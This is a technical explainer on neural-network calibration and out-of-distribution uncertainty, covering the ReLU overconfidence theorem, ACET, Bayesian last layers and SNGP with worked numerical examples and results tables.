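One way to prepare temperature scaling for shift is to include some unfamiliar images when fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, and labelled each with equal probabilities for all classes. For single networks, this gave the best calibration under shift, even though the textures had nothing to do with the task. But it often worsened calibration on familiar images.

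In the road-sign example, adding 100 textures with a logit difference of 6 to the 1,000 held-out signs raises the best temperature from 2 to about 2.65. Confidence on the unfamiliar sign falls from 0.95 to 0.91. But confidence on familiar signs also falls, from 0.88 to 0.82, although the network is still right about them 88% of the time. The network remains more confident about the unfamiliar sign than about familiar ones.

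For ensembles, the textures often worsened calibration on shifted images also, probably because averaging already lowers confidence. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they predict different classes. Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results under shift by applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. Scaling the averaged prediction instead gave better calibration on familiar images, probably because it reversed the drop in confidence caused by averaging. Ensembles of pretrained networks were the best calibrated overall.

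A more direct approach, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far away its nearest neighbours are in the network's feature space. When Roschewitz and colleagues added it to other corrections, calibration improved substantially on mammograms, got worse on tissue slides in some combinations, and changed little on many other tasks. We would expect these mixed results if distance is only loosely related to error. For example, a new scanner can move every image to a different part of feature space without making the diagnosis any harder.

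In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) mix the network's prediction with a fallback chosen in advance, weighting the two by the image's distance from the training data in feature space. The weight on the network never rises as the distance grows, and it approaches zero in the limit. Unlike temperature scaling, this guarantees that the prediction approaches the fallback for sufficiently distant images, whatever their logits are.

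Ziomek and colleagues report better calibration under shift, and in their tasks predictions were worse at greater distances. The method learns how quickly to reduce the weight by using differences in distance among familiar images, so it needs no unfamiliar ones. Its behaviour beyond the familiar images but short of the limit is therefore an extrapolation.

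## Why ReLU networks become more confident far from their training data

*TrustMix* has a fallback for distant inputs, but an ordinary network relies only on its own weights. ReLU networks are a very common type. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. An introspective classifier would instead become less confident as inputs moved farther from its training data.

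### Flat pieces that extend forever

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant, its bias. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the unit outputs this result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Once we know which units output zero for a given input, the rest of the calculation only multiplies by weights and adds constants. Each class's logit is therefore a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant:

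logit of class k = v_k · x + a_k

Here x is the input's list of features, v_k is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. All inputs that switch the same units on and off share the same weights and constants, and they form a region with flat sides. With N units there are at most 2^N regions, because each unit is either on or off. The outermost regions extend infinitely, so the network applies the same formula there at any distance.

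### The theorem

Take an input x and multiply all its features by a factor α that grows from 1. The scaled inputs αx lie on a straight line running outwards from the origin, the point where every feature is zero. The proof has four steps:

1. The line eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must run out of new ones to enter.
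2. In this last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, which changes linearly with α.
3. Let A be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over any other class B is α(v_A · x − v_B · x) + (a_A − a_B). The first bracket is positive, so the lead grows without limit, whatever the constants are.
4. The confidence in A is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

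Step 3 needs a single largest value, so Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Different weights can still tie for particular inputs, but a randomly chosen input has zero probability of being one of them, hence "almost any". The proof also covers convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling, since they all keep the network piecewise linear.

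Suppose a network has two classes, and when an input is scaled by a factor α, the larger logit exceeds the other by 2α. The confidence is 0.88 at α = 1, 0.98 at α = 2 and 0.998 at α = 3. The normalised entropy falls from 0.53 at α = 1 to 0.02 at α = 3, although the training data provide no more evidence about the scaled input than about the original.

Confidence can also fall before it rises. Suppose the input is scaled by a factor α and class A's logit exceeds the other class's by 5 − 2α. The network then gives A a probability of 0.95 at α = 1 and 0.5 at α = 2.5. At α = 5, it gives the other class a probability of 0.993.

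### Which networks escape

With temperature scaling, the network still becomes highly confident, only farther from the training data. In the two-class example, a temperature of 2 halves the lead, so the confidence reaches 0.998 at a factor of 6 instead of 3. Rejecting answers with low confidence doesn't help either, because the network's answers far from the training data have high confidence.

Unlike ReLU networks, some classifiers that compare an input with stored examples become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities approach an even split there if each logit is a weighted sum of squared exponential similarities to the training examples. For two classes whose weight differences add up to 10, their formula gives a confidence of at most 0.51 for any input more than about 3.5 kernel lengths from every training example. The RBF SVM in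 the road-sign experiment had no such guarantee, because its bias term remains when the similarities approach zero.

Newer networks often replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth version with no exactly flat pieces. The proof doesn't apply to them, but the behaviour seems similar. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3. Outside this range, the outputs of 14 of them grew without limit in both directions. If a classifier's logits grew this way, its confidence would tend to 1 for the same reason as in a ReLU network.

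In the remaining network, every unit had a positive weight on the input, so all the units' outputs approached zero as x became very negative, and the network's output became constant. A ReLU classifier that did this would violate Hein and colleagues' condition, because all its classes would have the same weights, zero. They call it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate the condition. This is probably true of large networks with many inputs.

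*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, which reduces the error in many small steps, converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin.

Layer normalisation removes the effect. It rescales the numbers in a layer to have mean zero and standard deviation one, separately for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation doesn't remove the effect, because after training it rescales every input by the same amounts, which it learned from the training data. Transformers normally include layer normalisation, so the theorem doesn't cover many of today's networks.

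*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output after training stays within a fixed bound. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit.

But a bounded logit can still be large. After layer normalisation, the outputs of 100 units always form a vector of length 10. If the last layer's weight vectors for two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, one class's logit can exceed the other's by as much as 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993. Nothing makes this difference smaller for unfamiliar inputs.

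### Scaled noise and real images

The theorem doesn't specify how large the scaling factor must be. To find out, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for house numbers.

Scaled images like these cannot occur in practice, because some of their pixel values exceed 1, the value for white. The group therefore also tested images with every value above 1 reduced to 1. On each dataset, at least 98.7% of these images still received a confidence above 95%. However, at a scaling factor of 8.1, about 88% of the random values end up at 1, which leaves a nearly white picture with scattered specks.

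The networks' confidence did fall on real unfamiliar images, which are not scaled copies of other images. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on new images of its own classes, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.738 on photographs of classrooms. These averages are still far above 0.1, the minimum for ten classes.

Very high confidence is nevertheless easy to find within the normal range of pixel values. For each noise image, the group changed every pixel by at most 0.3 and searched for the version on which the network was most confident. The average confidence on the resulting images rounded to 1.000, although they still looked like noise.

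### Training for low confidence on noise

The group also used this search to reduce the overconfidence, in a method called adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Half the images in each training step are noise, made partly by shuffling the pixels of training images and blurring the result. For each noise image, ACET looks for the nearby image that the network classifies most confidently. It then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence on that nearby image, while still fitting the labelled images. A simpler version, CEDA, lowers the confidence on the noise images themselves, without the search.

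The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Each cell contains the average confidence, followed by the AUROC for using lower confidence to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 / 0.850 | 0.327 / 0.978 | 0.263 / 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 / 0.856 | 0.761 / 0.850 | 0.764 / 0.852 |
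| Classrooms | 0.738 / 0.872 | 0.735 / 0.864 | 0.745 / 0.858 |
| Noise | 0.825 / 0.827 | 0.100 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 1.000 |
| Most confident neighbours of noise | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.985 / 0.032 | 0.112 / 0.999 |

ACET did not reduce accuracy, and it worked almost perfectly on noise and images close to noise. It also helped a lot with images of house numbers, but not at all with CIFAR-100 or images of classrooms. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce when unfamiliar images have a structure similar to that of the training images. A robot's images of unfamiliar objects usually have such a structure, since they are ordinary photographs.

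An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on handwritten digits, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, attribute this near certainty to using a single set of weights. They instead average predictions over many plausible weights for the last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed. A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) similarly averages over functions.

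They describe the last layer's weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained values. Its spread depends on how quickly the weights become less plausible, given the training data, as they move away from those values. This method, called a Laplace approximation, works on a network that has already finished training. With two classes, it replaces the lead by approximately

z = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

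where m is the average lead over the plausible weights and s is its standard deviation. The averaged confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The predicted class doesn't change, because z and m have the same sign.

Far from the training data, the average lead m and its standard deviation s both grow in proportion to the factor α, so the confidence levels off, as it does in a Gaussian process classifier (GPC) with a linear kernel. In the following example, m is again 2α, and s is either α or 4α.

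| Factor | Single set of weights | Standard deviation α | Standard deviation 4α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 10 | above 0.99999999 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Confidence stays below 1 in both Bayesian columns, but it still rises with distance. A limit of 0.96 expresses very little uncertainty, and Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem allows any limit below 1. A wider spread lowers the limit, but in this example it also lowers the confidence at factor 1. Real networks can avoid part of this trade-off if the spread is small in the directions that the training data cover well.

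The group chose the spread by looking for high confidence on familiar images and high entropy on random noise. They then tested the two-class networks on noise scaled up 100 times. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the average confidence on this noise was 98.9% with ordinary weights and 50.6% with the Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer also lowered confidence on familiar images, from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair and from 99.9% to 79.4% for a pair of handwritten digits. The 79.4% is probably far below the network's accuracy on those digits.

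The theorem covers only two classes, but the group also tested networks with more. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the Bayesian last layer reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100. For handwritten digits, confidence remained at 99.9%, though a version that covers all the layers and needs more computation reduced it to 55.6%. The group write that all their Bayesian methods performed well on such distant inputs, but the 99.9% result contradicts this.

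The last-layer method lowered confidence on real unfamiliar images but improved detection only slightly. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, while the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964. Most of the drop came from a general loss of confidence that also affected familiar images.

Bayesian networks don't guarantee full uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, so Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for those inputs. Another option is to replace the last layer with a Gaussian process.

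### Predictions that drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report almost the opposite of the ReLU theorem. As images and texts became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to approach a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. They call this best prediction the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, it assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so when the classes are equally common, the prediction is fully uncertain.

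The group tested this on eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches, and product reviews by new customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. On average, the more easily this classifier could tell the two sets apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to training, which makes each layer's weights respond strongly to the few directions in feature space that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar image produces features that point partly in other directions, so less of the signal passes through each layer. After several layers the biases dominate the output and produce roughly the optimal constant. Measurements on several image networks supported each part of this explanation.

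Their mathematical analysis is less complete. It shows that a deep network can respond to a very narrow set of directions, so other features lose almost all their strength. But the learned bias matches the optimal constant only if the training examples nearest the boundary have the same class proportions as the whole training set.

Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Digits altered to fool a network moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

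Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. For the product reviews, the group kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could produce some of the drift. The results are averages over whole test sets, which can hide very confident answers on individual inputs.

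A network whose output drifts all the way to the constant can still be confident. If 90% of the training images belong to one class, the constant gives that class a probability of 0.9, even for images unlike anything in the training data.

### How both findings can hold

A network's confidence depends on both the length and the direction of an input's features. Suppose one class's lead over another is 3 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second. A familiar image with features 2 and 0 has a lead of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. An unfamiliar image with features 0.5 and 1.94 is about as far from the origin, but its lead is only 1.7 and its confidence 0.84. This is the drift that Kang and colleagues observed. Multiplying the unfamiliar features by 4 raises the lead to 6.8 and the confidence to 0.999, as the ReLU theorem predicts.

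Real photographs differ from the training data mostly in direction, because the range of pixel values limits their length. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited length, so it doesn't apply to the scaled inputs in Hein and colleagues' proof.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They say unlimited growth occurs only in networks that predict numbers and have no normalisation, partly because a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1. But those probabilities can still approach 1, as they do in the ReLU theorem. Kang and colleagues also found similar shrinking features in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

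The drift is also compatible with the overconfidence Ovadia and colleagues found on corrupted photographs, because confidence can fall and still be too high.

Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a classifier decline to answer more often on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 if right, −4 if wrong, and 0 for declining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed answer is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As its predictions approach these averages, the network declines more often. On unfamiliar images, it received much more reward than an ordinary classifier that almost never declined.

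The comparison overstates the method's advantage, because an ordinary classifier can use the same penalties. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 0.8, so an ordinary classifier with this threshold would also decline more often as its confidence drifts down. However, this drift does not provide a guarantee for any particular input.

That matters most when an input has no natural limit, such as time. The ReLU proof also works when only one feature changes, provided one class has the largest weight on that feature in the last linear region reached. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predicted the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan, its date and the patient's earlier records. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans from 2016 onwards. They proved that ordinary ReLU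 classifiers become overconfident over such long gaps, and reduced the problem with a Bayesian last layer that adapts to each patient's history. They report substantially better long-term predictions, but had only 103 test observations from the later years.

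## A network built to track distance from its training data: SNGP

Far from the training data, a Bayesian last layer only keeps a network's confidence below 1, whereas a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel brings the prediction back to an even split between the classes. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) therefore used a Gaussian process as the last layer of a deep network. It also limited the weights of the earlier layers so that different inputs would keep different features, and named the method the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) revised the theory and tested the method on more kinds of data.

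The Oxford group justified distance awareness by averaging over models that fit the training data. Liu and colleagues instead justify it by considering the worst that could happen on unfamiliar inputs.

### The worst-case argument

Suppose all the training data come from one part of the input space, the training domain, and a classifier has learned the correct probabilities there. It has no information about the labels outside this domain. Liu and colleagues treat prediction as a game in which the classifier chooses its probabilities and nature then chooses the labels that cause the greatest loss. The minimax prediction is the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

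The loss can be the Brier score. With two classes, if the classifier gives class A a probability of p, the loss is (1 − p)² when the answer is A and p² when it is B. If a share q of such inputs belongs to A, the average loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

For any fixed p, the expected loss changes linearly with q, so it is highest when q is 0 or 1. The worst-case loss is therefore the larger of (1 − p)² and p². It is 0.81 at p = 0.9 and 0.49 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.5 the two terms are equal, and the loss is 0.25 for every q. Moving p in either direction makes one of the terms larger, so p = 0.5 is the only minimax prediction.

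With more classes, the minimax prediction gives them all the same probability. The result also holds for a family of other losses, including the one that networks usually train on. Inside the domain, nature has no freedom, and the classifier should use what it has learned. Liu and colleagues combine the two cases in one formula:

prediction = (chance of being inside) × (learned prediction) + (chance of being outside) × (even split)

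If the learned prediction is 0.95, the formula gives 0.86 when the chance of being inside is 0.8, and 0.545 when that chance is 0.1.

### What the argument takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the true probability of an input being inside the domain is known, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to show that a good solution must take this probability into account, and did not offer the formula as a practical algorithm.

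Their proof also assumes that each input is known to be inside or outside. When this is uncertain, the formula does not give the minimax prediction under the Brier score. In the example with a chance of 0.8, if every outside input has the label B, the true probability of A drops to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The minimax prediction is then 0.76, with a worst-case loss of 0.182, compared with 0.192 for the formula's 0.86. Once the chance of being inside drops below about 0.53, the minimax prediction is exactly 0.5. The formula would be right if the loss were the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. Under either loss, confidence should fall as the chance of being outside grows, so the general conclusion still holds.

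According to the theorem, an input just outside the domain should get the same even split as one a thousand times farther away. Uncertainty should rise gradually with distance only if the chance that an input is inside the domain falls gradually with distance. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption, and one could also estimate the chance without using distance. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in calling distance awareness a "necessary condition".

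Treating nature as an adversary is often far too cautious. Suppose that snow-covered stop signs lie outside the training domain, but a classifier labels them with 0.95 confidence and is right 95% of the time. Its average Brier loss is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, about a fifth of the 0.25 loss from an even split. At that confidence, its average loss is lower than the even split's whenever it is right more than 72.5% of the time.

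In 2022, Liu and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the even split is conservative. Their example of a worst case is a patient whose cancer needs a completely different treatment from the one the model's prediction implies. But they consider an uneven prediction sensible when a classifier trained on trucks is given a picture of a pickup truck.

The theory also assumes that every input outside the training data has one of the known labels, but a yield sign is neither "stop" nor "lorries prohibited". If both answers count as wrong, 0.5 is still the best prediction under the Brier loss, because the loss summed over the two classes is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.5.

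### A definition that ranks inputs the wrong way

Liu and colleagues define a classifier as distance aware if some measure of the uncertainty in its prediction, u(x), can be written as

u(x) = v(d(x))

where d(x) is the distance between the input x and the training data, and v is a monotonic function. In the 2020 paper, d(x) is the mean squared distance from x to all the training data. The 2022 paper drops the square. The table applies both versions to two training points, at −3 and 3.

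| Input | Mean squared distance (2020) | Mean distance (2022) | Distance to the nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, in the empty middle | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, a training point | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| 10, outside both | 109 | 10 | 7 |

Under the 2020 definition, a training point is farther from the training data than the empty middle is, the opposite of what the definition is meant to do. This happens because the mean squared distance equals a constant plus the squared distance from the input to the average of the training data, so it measures how far an input is from the centre of the data, even if there are no data there.

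The 2022 version doesn't fix this. Every point from −3 to 3 has a mean distance of 3 from the training data, so a classifier would have to be equally uncertain about all of them. In two dimensions, an empty region can again have a smaller mean distance than the training points themselves. With training data at the four corners of a square, (±3, ±3), the mean distance is 4.24 at the empty centre and 5.12 at a corner.

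The Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel doesn't satisfy the definition, although both papers name it as the classic model that does. With training points at −3 and 3 and a length scale of 1, its variance is near the maximum at 0 and at 10 and much lower at 3. No monotonic function of the 2020 distances can produce this pattern. The 2022 distances are equal at 0 and 3, so no function of them can either. Distance to the nearest training point is closer to what the term suggests, though the variance also depends on how many training points are nearby.

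The mistake has no effect on SNGP, which never computes d(x). A larger difficulty is that the definition requires a "suitable" distance but includes no method for finding one. For sentences, Liu and colleagues suggest similarity in meaning, which is itself hard to measure for arbitrary sentences.

### Feature collapse and the limit on the weights

A Gaussian process in the last layer can only compare the features it receives from the earlier layers. Those layers learn to separate the known classes and can discard everything else. Feature collapse occurs when they give clearly different inputs nearly the same features. For example, if a point's class depends only on its height, the network may keep only the height. It will then give a point 100 units to the right of the training data the same features as a training point at the same height, so no last layer can detect that the distant point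 is unfamiliar.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues want distances between features to stay in proportion to distances between inputs, within limits. For any two inputs x and x′ with features h(x) and h(x′),

L₁ × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L₂ × distance(x, x′)

with both constants positive. Mathematicians call this the bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper one stops tiny changes to the input from causing large changes in the features.

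Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which computes h(x) = x + g(x), adding a correction g(x) to its input x. If the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs, and α is below 1, then the distance between the block's outputs is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between its inputs. These bounds multiply from block to block. Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit on the corrections during training. At every step, it estimates the most a layer's weights can stretch any vector. If this exceeds a chosen bound c, it scales the weights down so that the maximum stretch is c.

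The guarantee is very loose. For 12 blocks with α = 0.95, L₁ is 0.05¹², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and L₂ is about 3,000. The network could make two inputs almost indistinguishable and still satisfy it. A much smaller α would tighten the limits, but it would force each block to pass on its input nearly unchanged, so the network could learn little.

In their 2020 image experiments, Liu and colleagues set c to 6, where the lower limit disappears, because smaller values made the network less accurate. They acknowledge that some other mechanism may be at work in these networks. For text, they set c to 0.95, but only on one dense layer after a pretrained language model.

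The network in the experiments also conflicts with the theory because it applied layer normalisation before the Gaussian process layer. Layer normalisation gives the same output for two sets of features that differ only in scale, so an input can move farther and farther from the training data without its normalised features doing the same.

A separate problem is that the surface distance between two inputs, measured in pixels or words, can differ from their distance in meaning. Visual noise changes many pixels without changing what an image shows, and adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. In 2022, Liu and colleagues showed that limits on the surface distance still imply limits on the distance in meaning, but these are looser by an amount that depends on how much the two distances differ. This is not much reassurance, because the original limits can already be as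 wide as 10⁻¹⁶ to 3,000.

### The Gaussian process layer

For 50,000 training images, an exact Gaussian process would need a table of 2.5 billion similarities. SNGP replaces the table with 1,024 random features, computed from the network's own features h:

Φ(h) = √(2/1024) × cos(Wh + b)

The entries of W are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the entries of b are random numbers between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The dot product of two inputs' random features is approximately exp(−d²/2), the squared exponential similarity at distance d. This is because, for each entry, the product of the two cosines averaged over the random shift b is half the cosine of w · (h − h′), where w is the corresponding row of W. Averaging that cosine over w gives exp(−d²/2).

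Each class's logit is then a weighted sum of the 1,024 random features, and the network learns these weights together with its other layers. In the last pass through the training data, a Laplace approximation estimates how uncertain the weights are. For two classes, with τ a constant that keeps the calculation stable, the covariance Σ of the weights is given by

Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over training examples of p(1 − p) ΦΦᵀ

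and the variance of a new input's logit is ΦᵀΣΦ. Every training example reduces the variance for inputs with similar random features. The reduction depends on p, the probability that the network gives the example. An example at 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one at 0.99 has a weight of only 0.0099.

The final step reduces the logit according to its variance, with the formula that Kristiadi and colleagues use, and converts it to a probability. The reduction has a modest effect on its own. A logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982 when the variance is 0, and 0.967 when the variance is 1, the maximum for the basic kernel. Most of the drop in confidence therefore has to come from the logit returning to zero, as it does in an ordinary GPC.

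With random features, the logit of a distant input only approximately returns to zero. The input's true similarity to the training examples is practically 0, but the approximation is typically off by about 0.03 in either direction, and the cosines keep oscillating however far the input moves. In a test with a single input variable, Liu and colleagues found small periodic fluctuations where the exact prediction was flat.

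### Tests against deep ensembles

Liu and colleagues first mapped uncertainty in the plane for two classes shaped like ovals or interlocking moons. Deep ensembles and dropout were uncertain near the boundary between the classes and confident elsewhere, even far from the data. With a Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation, uncertainty still largely followed the boundary. Only SNGP produced a map resembling that of an exact Gaussian process, with high uncertainty in every direction away from the data.

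The main chart in the 2020 paper does not compare the methods quite fairly. It shows the variance of the logit for SNGP, but for the ensembles it shows how close the probability is to 0.5. An appendix plots the probabilities for all the methods, and there the decision boundary has a stronger influence on SNGP's uncertainty as well.

The table gives the 2022 results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over ten runs. Each deep ensemble contains ten networks. The AUROC columns show how well low confidence distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In the last column, the unfamiliar images come from the other CIFAR collection and look much like the training images but show different classes.

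| | Accuracy, clean / corrupted | ECE in points, clean / corrupted | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, other CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Ordinary network | 95.8% / 79.0% | 2.8 / 15.3 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.8% / 79.1% | 1.7 / 10.0 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 95.7% / 79.3% | 1.7 / 9.9 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4% / 80.4% | 1.1 / 9.2 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
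| Ensemble of SNGPs | 96.4% / 81.1% | 0.9 / 4.2 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Ordinary network | 80.4% / 55.0% | 10.7 / 25.8 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 80.3% / 55.3% | 3.4 / 5.9 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 80.3% / 55.3% | 3.0 / 6.0 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5% / 57.6% | 4.1 / 14.6 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 82.5% / 58.2% | 2.8 / 6.4 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

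SNGP matches the ordinary network's accuracy and has much better calibration. Deep ensembles are more accurate, but they are worse than SNGP at detecting house numbers, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images their ECE is more than twice as high. SNGP is also faster than an ensemble, taking 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in the 2020 tests, compared with 38.10 for an ensemble and 3.91 for an ordinary network.

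The improvement almost disappears when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. When they come from the other CIFAR collection, SNGP raises the AUROC by 0.009 for one network and 0.003 for the other, and the ensembles do better. SNGP is also much less well calibrated under shift, with its ECE on CIFAR-10 rising from 1.7 points on clean images to 9.9 on corrupted ones.

Spectral normalisation, the part that is supposed to preserve distances, makes hardly any difference in this table. The Gaussian process layer does just as well without it, except that the network trained on CIFAR-100 is slightly worse at detecting house numbers. In the 2020 results the difference was large, with an ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images of 17.5 points without spectral normalisation and 9.0 with it.

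One change between the papers might explain this. In 2022, Liu and colleagues fitted the overall scale of the kernel on held-out familiar images, and they note that this scale works much like a temperature. Fitting it would improve calibration with or without spectral normalisation. Some of SNGP's advantage over the ordinary network in the table may therefore come from temperature scaling, which the ordinary network apparently didn't receive. The scale cannot explain the better detection of house numbers, because Liu and colleagues found that it has little effect on detection.

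The measure of uncertainty also matters. In 2020 the group scored unfamiliar images with K / (K + the sum of exp(logit) over the K classes), which depends on the size of the logits as well as their differences. If ten logits are all 0, this score is 0.5, and if they are all 5, it is 0.007, although each class has a probability of 0.1 in both cases. With this score, SNGP detected unfamiliar images better than the ensembles on all four pairs of datasets, compared with two in 2022, when the group used ordinary confidence.

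The evidence for spectral normalisation is stronger for text. CLINC contains requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services, with 150 training sentences for each service, plus 1,500 requests that none of the services can handle. The table gives the results for BERT, a pretrained language model. The ECE covers both kinds of request, and the times come from the 2020 paper.

| | Accuracy | ECE in points | AUROC | Milliseconds per request |
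|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.5% | 2.4 | 0.897 | 10.4 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 3.7 | 0.922 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 7.5 | 0.941 | 18.9 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 1.4 | 0.969 | 17.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 1.3 | 0.964 | 84.5 |

Here the two changes improved calibration only together, and each made it worse on its own. SNGP performed about as well as an ensemble in a fifth of the time. But the researchers normalised only one dense layer, so the theorem about residual blocks doesn't explain this success.

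On the bacterial DNA data, where every method tested by Ovadia and colleagues had done poorly, SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.672, about the same as an ensemble's 0.671. At that level, the model is still less uncertain about DNA from an unknown class than about DNA from a known one in about a third of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues recommend combining SNGP with ensembles, since the two methods address different weaknesses. Doing so more than halved the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But combining methods can also make a model underconfident. Adding dropout raised SNGP's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 3.0 points to 12.8.

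Training an ordinary network with AugMix, which adds distorted copies of the training images, is a simpler change that sometimes helped more than SNGP. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this network had an ECE of 3.5 points, compared with SNGP's 9.9, and its accuracy was 8 percentage points higher. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 13.1, worse than SNGP's 6.0. AugMix has an advantage in this test because its distortions make the training images more like the corrupted ones. AugMix also requires someone to know in advance which distortions leave an image's content unchanged.

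### DUQ and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, stores one central point in feature space for each class. The score for a class is a squared exponential similarity between the input's features and that point, and the highest score serves as the confidence. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so an unfamiliar sign can score 0.02 for both known types, while a sign halfway between them might score 0.6 for both. To prevent feature collapse, DUQ penalises the network in training if its output responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. Liu and colleagues object that this can push residual blocks towards passing on their input unchanged. In their 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, DUQ was 94.7% accurate, compared with 96.0% for an ordinary network, and its ECE on corrupted images was 18.3 points. They also found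 DUQ hard to train with many classes.

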